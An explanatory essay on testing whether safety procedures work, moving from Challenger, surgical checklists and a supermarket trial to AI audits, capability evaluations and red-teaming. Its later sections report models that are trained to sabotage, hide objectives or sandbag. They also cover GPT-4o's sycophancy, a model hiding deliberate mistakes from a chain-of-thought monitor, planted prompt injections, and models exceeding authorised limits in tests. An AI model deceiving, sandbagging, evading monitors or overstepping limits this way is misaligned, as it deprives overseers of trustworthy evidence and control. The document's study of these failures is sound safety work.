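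The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the decision to launch Challenger. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she recalls that she first suspected managers of recklessly waiving requirements. She came to believe that both engineers and managers had sincerely thought the shuttle was safe, because of their analyses of the damage and the successful flights that followed. She called this process *normalisation of deviance*, in which a group gradually comes to see something as normal that its own standards once treated as a fault.

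The commission was harsher and concluded that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The remedy depends on which account is right. An organisation can replace a few managers who gambled with other people's lives, but if a whole group followed its approved procedures to a false conclusion, new managers are likely to do the same. NASA's later history supports Vaughan's account. Its engineers and managers got used to pieces of insulating foam hitting the shuttle during launch, and in 2003 a foam strike led to the loss of Columbia and another seven astronauts.

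### Telling skilled adaptation from drift

Adapting a rule well and drifting dangerously away from it can look the same at the time, because in both cases someone departs from the rule, the work gets done faster, and nothing goes wrong.

Researchers from the Dutch air force and three other institutions studied departures from rules in a flight squadron with 55 staff and about 30 aircraft (Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, 2022, *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*). They asked twelve of the staff what made their job difficult and how they coped. The answers described 33 situations in which goals conflicted, nearly always because following a rule got in the way of safety, training or productivity.

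The staff had a workaround for 22 of the 33. Ten workarounds stayed within the rules. For example, crews had to carry many documents on their tablets and lost time looking for the right procedure, so somebody built a single file with shortcuts to them all. The other twelve broke a rule or guideline, and nobody outside the squadron could see seven of these. Most workarounds saved time. The researchers rated four as safer than the official method and four as slightly riskier, and three of the riskier ones broke a rule. The squadron had tested only one workaround for new risks and shared only one with other units.

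Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that organisations do better when they combine the two views of rules. Their study gives this only modest support, because they picked the squadron for what they thought was its skill at workarounds, they rated the risks from what the staff told them, and Dekker is a co-author. Most of the steps towards the Challenger launch would also have looked only "slightly riskier" to the people who took them.

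The study suggests three signs that a departure from a rule is sound: people know what the rule is for, others can see the change, and somebody has assessed its risks. These signs give mixed results when applied to three of the accidents.

| Departure from the rule | Did people know what the rule was for? | Could others see the change? | Did anyone assess its risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring uranium into a tank at Tokaimura | Barely: the workers had little training about chain reactions | Not the regulator | No |
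| Using the wrong identification code over Iraq | No: the helicopter crews did not know that another code applied there | Not the fighter pilots | No |
| Flying the shuttle with damaged O-rings | Yes | Engineers and project managers, but not the officials who approved the launch | Yes, repeatedly |

People need to know a rule's purpose, but knowing it is not always enough to prevent failure. It would have helped at Tokaimura, but Challenger's engineers knew what an O-ring was for, and the shuttle was still lost.

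Visibility is a better sign, provided that the people who rely on the rule can see the change. In all three accidents, somebody who depended on the written procedure did not know that others had abandoned it. But staff hide workarounds when they expect punishment. Members of the Dutch squadron said that their strict compliance regime was a strong reason for keeping quiet. A company that wants to see departures from procedure has to let people report them without automatic blame. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues suggest that staff explain a departure to colleagues and supervisors and review it with them afterwards.

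Risk assessment is the least reliable of the three signs when the people who do it also want to go ahead. NASA did plenty of analysis, but it accepted more damage as it found more. A more demanding test is whether somebody wrote down beforehand what result would make them stop, and then stopped when they got it.

The fire Dodge lit at Mann Gulch would have failed two of these tests, because he had no time to explain it to his men or have anyone check it. The tests therefore suit lasting changes to routine better than split-second decisions. For those decisions, organisations need training and emergency exceptions agreed in advance.

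Whether reviewers notice drift also depends on what they compare a change with. If a team cuts a 14-day test by a tenth at each release, each cut looks small, but after seven releases the test lasts less than seven days. Reviewers who look only at the previous release will see a test that is about a day shorter, and they would have to check the original rule to see that half of it has gone.

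## How to find out whether a procedure works

A reviewer who compares a shortened test with the original rule can see how much of the test is left, but not whether it ever protected anyone. A log of what the test has caught may not settle this either, because a useful check can go many releases without catching anything. If a check would catch a severe defect in 2 per cent of a company's releases, the chance that it catches nothing in 20 releases is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.67. About two out of three companies with this check would therefore have an empty log after 20 releases.

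The empty log should change a manager's mind only slightly. If she first thought the check was equally likely to work this well or to catch nothing, she should lower her estimate of the chance that it works from 50 per cent to 40 per cent (0.67 / 1.67). By the rule of three, she would need about 150 releases without a catch to be confident that the check is less useful than this. At one release a month, that would take more than twelve years, and both the models and the check will have changed by then. To find out sooner, she has to compare outcomes with and without the check.

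### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Hospitals have made this comparison on a large scale. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For example, the team checks that it has the right patient, that the patient has had antibiotics and that no sponge is missing.

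*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compares 3,733 patients who had operations before eight hospitals introduced a checklist with 3,955 who had them afterwards. The hospitals were in eight countries, including India, Tanzania and the United States. The death rate fell from 1.5 per cent to 0.8, and the complication rate from 11 per cent to 7. Within weeks of publication, Britain's National Health Service began introducing the checklist nationwide.

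*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a whole province would get the same benefit. Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist from July 2010, and all the hospitals studied had adopted one by that September. The study compared the three months before adoption with the three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but chance could explain both differences.

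One possible explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 per cent of operations. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted these figures in an editorial on the study, which The Hospitalist covered in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The figures also date from 2013, so even if they were accurate, they would not show what happened in the first months.

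Another explanation is that Haynes and colleagues introduced much more than a checklist. They also told each hospital where its practice was weak, required support from its management, put a local colleague in charge and helped train the staff. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* mentions a debate over whether the checklist or the accompanying change in culture produced the improvement. Urbach and colleagues note that only studies with team training or a wider safety programme had matched the original result. But 97 of their 101 hospitals also ran a special programme when they introduced the checklist, so this explanation holds only if most of those programmes were weaker than Haynes's.

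The hospitals also had different patients and started from different standards. About 60 per cent of the Ontario procedures were day surgery, which has a low death rate, compared with about 10 per cent of the procedures in the earlier study by Haynes and colleagues. In that study's four richer hospitals, the death rate fell from 0.9 per cent to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance. The fall was clear only in the four poorer hospitals, where the rate went from 2.1 per cent to 1.0 per cent. A checklist can help most where staff often skip basic steps, and before the study, only a third of patients received all six of the steps that the researchers tracked.

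Finally, the first study may have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on without the checklist, so it could not separate the checklist's effect from that of anything else that improved at the same time. The Ontario study has the same weakness.

The Ontario results rule out a halving of the death rate, but they are consistent with anything from a reduction of about a fifth to a slight increase, so they don't show that the checklist does nothing. If the small observed fall was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be well worth a few minutes per operation. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which infections after bowel surgery fell by half but the overall death rate did not fall.

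An AI developer that copies another company's procedure may get a different result. If a rival's red team finds many faults because its members are skilled and its managers delay launches to fix the faults, the written instructions will be the least useful part to copy.

### Taking rules away from supermarkets

*The Woolworths Project* (Oberg, 2017) describes a trial in which Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, removed safety procedures from some of its stores. The trial lasted about a year and covered 30 stores in Queensland. Ten stores carried on as before. Ten dropped every safety procedure that the law did not require. Another ten dropped the same procedures, and their managers also attended three workshops on how to manage safety themselves. Of the 20 stores that were free to choose, 19 gave up the monthly "safety pack" of checklists and forms.

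Injuries that caused lost working time fell significantly in the stores with workshops (p = 0.03), and Oberg thinks the programme was the likely reason. She gives no injury result for the stores that only dropped the rules, although they provide the cleanest test of the rules' effect. The trial therefore gives some support to the workshops and very little to the idea that removing rules makes people safer. It also doesn't show whether removing them is harmless.

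Even the workshop result needs caution. Oberg does not mention assigning stores at random, and the store names suggest that neighbouring stores often went into the same group, so local differences may have affected the comparison. Staff in the workshop stores may also have reported fewer of their injuries, though Oberg saw no sign of this. Woolworths paid for her doctoral scholarship, and her supervisors were Dekker and Rae, both critics of safety bureaucracy. The results appeared in a report for the company and apparently not in a journal.

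The trial also left legally required procedures, such as fire evacuation, in place. Most injuries in a supermarket are strains, cuts and falls, so the injury rate would be a poor measure of whether procedures meant to prevent deaths work.

### Outside approval of software changes

Many companies require a manager or a board outside the team to approve each change to their software. DORA, a research programme that Google now owns, surveys people who work on software. Its 2019 *State of DevOps* report found that respondents whose companies required such approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the lowest performers at delivering software. The report found no evidence that companies requiring approval had fewer failed changes.

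This fits the suspicion that an approver who has not worked on a change can rarely spot its faults. But the survey is observational, and companies with dangerous systems or a bad record are probably more likely to require approval. Suppose changes at such companies would fail 20 per cent of the time without an approval board and 10 per cent with one, while changes at other companies fail 10 per cent of the time without one. A survey would find a 10 per cent failure rate in both groups, and the board would look useless even though it had halved failures. The respondents also reported their own results. A failed change usually means an outage that engineers soon reverse.

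DORA's finding is a good reason for a company to test its own approval board, but it is not enough to justify abolishing a board that guards against irreversible failures.

### Recording what each check catches alone

The cheapest method for a developer is to log which checks catch each defect. The log is most useful if the developer runs every check on every defect, including those that another check has already caught. Otherwise, later checks run only on the defects that earlier ones missed, and the developer can't tell how many of the others they could have caught.

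Suppose the invented company has its evaluators and its red team examine the same models separately. The evaluators find 40 defects, the red team finds 30, and 20 defects are on both lists. The company would have missed 20 defects without the evaluators and 10 without the red team. These numbers are a better guide to what each group contributes than the totals, but a manager should also look at how severe the defects were, because the red team's 10 may include the only one that could have killed somebody.

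The overlap can also be used to estimate how many defects both teams missed. The evaluators found 20 of the red team's 30 defects, or two-thirds. If they find two-thirds of all defects, the 40 they found imply a total of about 60. The teams found 50 different defects between them, so both missed about 10. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of the next catch is marked.

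The estimate assumes that each team misses defects independently of the other. If both overlook the same kinds of attack, their lists will overlap more than they otherwise would, and the estimate will be too low. The method also needs a few dozen defects, so it works for wrong answers, leaked personal data or prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It cannot measure a check for something nobody has ever found.

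### Leaving a step out at random

A company can avoid the main weakness of the checklist and software studies by choosing at random which changes skip a step. Suppose it requires a second engineer to approve every change to a chatbot's instructions. It could release a random half of these changes without approval and count how many in each group it later has to withdraw. Because the groups were chosen at random, a large difference between them would almost certainly be due to the approval.

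A trial that compares changes made with and without approval needs a large sample. If 2 per cent of changes go wrong with approval and 4 per cent without it, a company needs about 1,140 changes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 100 changes a week, the trial would take about 23 weeks.

The company also has to decide when to draw lots for which changes skip approval. If engineers find out only after submitting a change that it will skip approval, the trial measures what the approver catches. If they know before they start work, it also measures whether expecting to need approval makes them more careful. The trial is acceptable only for changes that are easy to reverse and unlikely to hurt anyone, and the company should stop early if faults accumulate. It should also agree in advance what result would lead it to drop the approval step, since Rae found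 that companies kept useless activities even after helping to run trials of them.

Nobody could run the same trial for catastrophes. Suppose a review reduces the rate of disasters from one in 500 releases to one in 1,000. To have the same chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 23,500 releases in each group, and about 70 releases across both groups would end in disaster.

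### Planting defects for auditors to find

A developer can test whether its audit would find a severe defect that is too rare to wait for. Someone deliberately builds such a defect into a model and gives the model to auditors who do not know what the defect is. No user is exposed to it during the test.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether auditors could find a flaw that had been deliberately trained into a model (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). Developers often train a model using a *reward model*, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers made up a list of things that reward models wrongly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes where it does not belong, and trained a model to exploit these preferences and hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three that could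 examine its weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to it, failed.

The restricted group had only one team, so this result is only a hint that access matters. But it bears directly on how much access a developer should give its outside testers, because a tester who can only chat with a model may give it a clean report when he had no way to find the fault.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 and released it for others to practise on. They tried getting the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and having it complete a passage about "the assistant" in the third person. These methods had revealed something about the scorers in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of attempts on the original, respectively, but they almost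 never worked on the copy once it had learned to hide its aim. A method that finds one planted defect may therefore miss a very similar one. The researchers did not repeat the contest between human teams, so its result still comes from four teams and one model.

AI agents can also do the auditing, though less well. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the original problem in 13 per cent of attempts and tended to get stuck on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent.

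### Testing a real audit

Anthropic has also planted defects to test the kind of audit it runs before a release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless models for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

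The agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded incriminating conversations with the other two, but averaging them with thousands of others hid the evidence. In this test, finding those two took a person reading the worst conversations, and a manager who cut that step to save two hours would have missed them. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have caught the saboteurs without human help if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones, because the saboteurs would then have stood out. They also had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so passing the test is closer to meeting a minimum standard than to proving that the audit would catch a deceptive model.

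Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used planted defects to measure how much each auditing tool helps. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. An AI investigator, based on a small Claude model, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and had ten guesses each time. It identified the habit in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool, which has another model write many varied texts for the tested model to continue.

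Some tools made the investigator less successful. One, which altered the suspect model's internal activity to make it more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Other tools found good evidence when the researchers tested them alone, but the investigator seldom used them, could not separate the evidence from the noise, or failed to see what it meant. A developer that tests its tools one at a time may therefore misjudge how much they help in an audit.

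Looking only at average results can also lead a manager to discard a tool that is good at detecting a particular defect. Giving the investigator summaries of conversations from an automated auditing program lowered its overall success rate to 30.9 per cent. But with the summaries it recognised models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them.

The results also depend on how the researchers planted the habit. The best tool found more than 80 per cent of habits that a model had learned from written descriptions of itself, but helped much less when the model had learned from examples. A developer should therefore plant the same defect in several ways before trusting its audit.

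A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored audit conversations on how hard they were to distinguish from real use. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the score from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, so most of the conversations were still fairly easy to tell apart from real use. The added realism did not significantly affect how often the models cheated, which is mildly reassuring, but a model that was concealing bad behaviour might have reacted differently.

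Every test with planted defects also needs some models without them, because an auditor who flags every model would otherwise get a perfect score. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* studies models that deliberately underperform in tests. One way to detect them is to check whether extra effort to draw out their abilities improves their results. This effort sometimes improved the results of honest models too, so the method would have led to false accusations.

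### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer can use one to find out what each of its procedures is for. The developer starts with a claim, such as that nobody without training can use the model to make a pathogen, and breaks it into smaller claims. For each smaller claim, the developer lists the evidence and the procedure that produces it. A procedure that supports none of these claims may be unnecessary. The developer can also see which claims still need a procedure to support them.

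The safety case has to include evidence about results, such as the share of planted defects that an audit found, because tracing procedures this way does not show that they work. For example, the mine that collected 8,000 Take 5 cards could have listed them under the claim that its workers spot hazards before starting a job.

A safety case can become clutter. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently drawn up a safety case for it with the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise and was full of errors. When BAE presented the work as finished, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified.

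Haddon-Cave put much of the blame on a general belief that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some thirty years. People who trusted that record saw the safety case as a way to document what they already believed. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

### The dispute over safety cases for AI

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, warn in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the same could happen to AI safety cases. They object that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the method but mostly apply the method at the end of development, to justify releasing a finished model. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of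 decisions made throughout its development, not just because it passed its tests.

They also find weak arguments in published examples. One example bases its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on test results, without explaining why those results justify the claim. Their own outline covers development, release and use, and requires evidence at each stage. For weapons knowledge, for instance, a developer would have to consider what to leave out of the training data before considering filters.

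Developers could fairly reply that the comparison with engines is limited. An engineer can calculate the load that will break a turbine blade, but nobody can yet work out from a training plan how a model will behave, so developers have to rely more on tests of the finished model. They still need to record their earlier decisions, and if tests are the main evidence, measuring how much the tests miss becomes even more important.

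Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes the more basic objection that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people worse at finding the truth. He thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development, and that his complaint applies to bad safety cases.

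The reply is right about the intention, but the Nimrod's safety case came from an industry with long experience of the method. A team that must argue that its product is safe has a reason to stop looking for hazards once the argument seems good enough. Haddon-Cave proposed calling the document a "risk case" to focus attention on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

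A company could test its safety reviews by planting errors in its own paperwork. Before the executives review a safety case, someone could insert a false test result or delete the evidence for an important claim. If nobody notices, the company has learned, without an accident, that the review is not protecting anyone. It would have to correct the document before anyone relied on it.

### Estimating a risk that has never materialised

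Logs and randomized trials suit failures that are frequent and small. For catastrophes that have never happened, a developer has to plant defects, measure how well each barrier catches them, and use a safety case to argue how the results combine. Records of past releases cannot confirm the resulting estimate.

Suppose the invented company sends 300 planted attacks to its classifier and another 300 to its monitoring staff, and each barrier stops all of them. The company can be fairly confident that each barrier misses less than 1 per cent of such attacks. It can multiply these two rates to conclude that fewer than one attack in 10,000 would get past both only if the misses are independent, and these tests do not show whether they are.

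The company would have to send about 30,000 attacks through the whole system, and see none get past both barriers, to demonstrate the combined figure directly. Computers can generate that many, but a weak classifier would let through more than the monitoring staff could review. An easier test is to collect the attacks that get past the classifier and count how many also get past the staff. If the staff miss those more often than other attacks, the two barriers share a weakness.

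Even 30,000 attacks would cover only the kinds that somebody thought of. The company should therefore have people who did not work on its threat model write some of the attacks, and its safety case should list the kinds of attack it has not tested.

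## Tests and approvals before release

Developers have tested few of their pre-release checks on planted defects, so most evidence about these checks comes from individual releases. Three decisions at OpenAI are especially informative. The company released an update that had passed its tests and then withdrew it, released a powerful model with restrictions, and held another model back.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

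On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some of them for very personal advice.

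The company had run four kinds of check:

- Automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of the model's personality, gave generally good results.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help.
- Experienced staff talked to the model at length, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off.
- In an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small number of users and measures their reactions, people seemed to like it.

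The only warning was a vague concern among some staff about a change in tone and style. Nobody had formally raised sycophancy as a problem in this update, and no test measured it, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems. Managers had to weigh the staff's concern against good metrics, and they launched the update because users had liked it.

The A/B test could hardly have detected the problem. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and strengthening the kinds that score well. For this update, it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It then used the same ratings to help judge the A/B test, so a flattering model would do well in both training and testing. A bigger test of the same kind would probably have made the managers more confident in the update.

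By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published on April 29, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. OpenAI disclosed those doubts three days later in the longer account.

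OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Giving testers more power would hold up some good updates. How many depends on how often testers feel uneasy about an update that is fine, and OpenAI does not give that figure in either account. Suppose that 5 updates in 100 have a serious behaviour fault, and that testers are uneasy about 60 per cent of the faulty updates and 20 per cent of the sound ones. They would raise doubts about 22 updates, only 3 of them faulty, so a veto would block 19 sound updates. It would be less wasteful to let a tester's doubt trigger a few days of extra tests aimed at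 whatever seems wrong. Sycophancy is fairly easy to test for once someone names it, for instance by asking the model the same question as two users with opposite opinions.

### Capability evaluations

The result of a capability evaluation can change which safeguards a developer adds, who gets access and whether the model comes out at all.

In September 2026, such tests changed who could use a new model's most advanced abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra, the company's new flagship, as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. Two days before the release, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

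Some of these tests needed a lot of time. When OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a widely used browser, it took 29 hours to produce a working attack, so a test that stopped after a day would have found none. That first attack worked against a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official version.

The biological tests made less difference. OpenAI uses four sets of written questions to judge whether a model could help a beginner make a known biological weapon. Most of the questions are about fixing laboratory work that has gone wrong. The company compares each score with a threshold based on how well experts do.

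| Subject of the questions | Threshold (%) | Astra's score (%) | Score if refusals count as correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments, some with images | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may be able to answer more of them than its raw score reflects. Astra refused to fully answer 16 of the 60 hands-on questions, enough that whether it passed depended on how refusals were counted.

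Counted this way, Astra passed three of the four tests, but a pass is weaker evidence than a fail. A model that cannot explain why an experiment went wrong is unlikely to guide a beginner through one, so a low score is good evidence that the risk is low. A high score means the developer can no longer use these tests to argue that the model is safe, but it does not show that the risk is high, because a beginner with excellent written advice may still fail at the laboratory bench. OpenAI therefore rates Astra "High" as a precaution, and says that studies of people working in real laboratories might eventually change its mind.

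OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests are *saturated*, meaning that models now score too high for the results to distinguish between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 per cent of dangerous models and 95 per cent of harmless ones pass a test. A manager who first thinks a model is 50 per cent likely to be dangerous should raise her estimate to 51 per cent if it passes and lower it to 17 per cent if it fails. The test could therefore still be useful, but only when a model fails.

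The four tests made almost no difference for Astra, because its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, already had the High rating and the protections that go with it. They did help with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model that followed later that month. Luna scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on all four, so OpenAI did not run the harder biological tests on it. A developer could reasonably keep saturated tests as a quick screen for smaller models, since dropping them would save very little time. But citing their results as new evidence about the largest models would be misleading.

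The laboratory studies that could settle the question may take months, because people have to learn techniques and cells take time to grow. If the protections for a High model are already in place, the developer can release the model without waiting for the studies. It only needs to wait for them before relaxing those protections.

The more urgent question is whether a model has reached the Critical level in biology, where it could help an expert create a new kind of threat. OpenAI tests this with unpublished experimental results, which the model cannot have memorised. In one test, a model predicts how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. Astra scored at most 0.45, below the threshold of 0.75, and it also stayed below the Critical level in the other three tests.

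The basis for these thresholds is weak. OpenAI, which says they were difficult to set, based them on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It published the new thresholds on the same day as the scores, so readers have to trust that it chose them before it saw the scores. It is also retiring an older test, partly because some versions of the model inferred how many answers were correct from a label in the test's code containing "single_true".

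A low score on questions about dangerous knowledge is reassuring only if the model tried its best. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on such questions and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read each model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, caught less than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This does not show that Astra would underperform deliberately without being told to, but OpenAI concludes that the company probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

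### Red-teaming

Red-teaming can find ways round a model's safeguards before criminals do. Developers usually repair the weaknesses it finds, then run another round of attacks. Before Astra's release, OpenAI's automated red-teaming found new ways to get the model to help write cyberattacks, and engineers added protections against those methods.

Four outside companies also attacked the model and found nothing that met OpenAI's standard for a serious weakness. They may have had a harder task, because much of the internal testing used Astra's chain of thought and the detailed rules behind its safeguards. The outside companies could still see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack. Internal and outside testers may also have counted weaknesses differently, so comparing their results gives only modest support to the idea that more access helps testers find weaknesses.

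Red-teaming scores can overstate how well a model resists new attacks. In one set of tests, Astra refused 97.3 per cent of attempts to get high-risk biological help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8 per cent. But OpenAI had built the attacks to defeat its earlier models, so much of the difference comes from fixing known weaknesses. Half the attacks came from a program that had played no part in Astra's training, which suggests that some of the improvement extends to new attacks.

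Tests by Gray Swan, an outside security company, give a better idea of the remaining risk. The company hid malicious instructions in material that Astra read while coding or using a computer. An attacker with 15 tries had an 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, down from 27 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Red-teaming attacks need not take long. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming used the equivalent of 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, which 10,000 such chips could complete in 20 hours. People need more time to understand a successful attack, fix the weakness and check that the fix has not created another. A company that schedules red-teaming for the last few days before a launch may find weaknesses it has no time to fix.

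### From six months of testing to a few days

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its safety tests of the original GPT-4o into one week. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to test a newer model, o3. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

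The reply is partly right. GPT-4's testers probably spent part of their six months inventing tests that OpenAI could reuse, and computers can run thousands of attacks overnight. A developer can also begin testing before a model is finished. In survey answers published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. Like overlapping the vaccine trials, starting early saves time without losing evidence, as long as somebody checks whether the early results still hold for the finished model.

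Automation helps much less with faults that nobody has thought of. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update later in the same month as its reply. The automated tests had found no problem, and only people who had spent time with the model had noticed anything odd.

Some tests also take longer than they used to. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations questioned models as a user would question a chatbot. A test that gives a model a 29-hour task cannot finish in an afternoon, even with more computers.

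Lack of time was still a problem in September 2026. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release and found that it could do much more reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing anything down. Astra solved competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved ones that take people about 4 minutes. Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. Both abilities could help a model evade a monitor that reads its reasoning.

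The institute did not find out whether Astra could do this in practice. It could not complete its tests of the model on longer tasks, and it wrote in the system card that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI had run such tests itself and found that Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when told to try. The company therefore knew about the problem when it released the model, but the institute could not check how serious it was.

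Developers could help outsiders judge whether a test was long enough by publishing when they found each serious fault, since the number of days alone is not enough to tell. The same records would show whether Anthropic's 14-day wait is long enough.

### Testers from outside

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason to use outside testers. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra illustrate this. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised tasks. In one of the company's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a forbidden part of the system in 55.4 per cent of attempts, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK institute found Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised *supply-chain attacks*, which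 tamper with software that other people will install. The attacks took place in a simulation, and both results may be correct, since the tests gave the model different opportunities to break the rules. OpenAI's results alone would have given too favourable a view of the model.

Outside tests can also cause harm if testers do not contain the model properly. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits in tests run by two partners.

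Outside testers cannot stop a release, so they depend on persuading the developer or informing the public. A developer can make both harder by limiting what testers see and what they may publish. METR (2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol in June with good technical access, including the model's full chain of thought and a version without its usual restrictions. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account.

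Developers are now trying *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company for weeks or months. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give them employee-like access. The companies then spent weeks negotiating with evaluators over publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that, as late as October 5, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Their fear that trade secrets would reach rivals is reasonable, but the details a company wants to protect sometimes show how risky a model is.

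CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under an arrangement Anthropic announced on October 15, six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights, and those in the lowest of the three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

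OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Apollo Research will put six people inside the company for four months, to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, Transluce will assess the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine what happens inside OpenAI's models. OpenAI may ask Apollo for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

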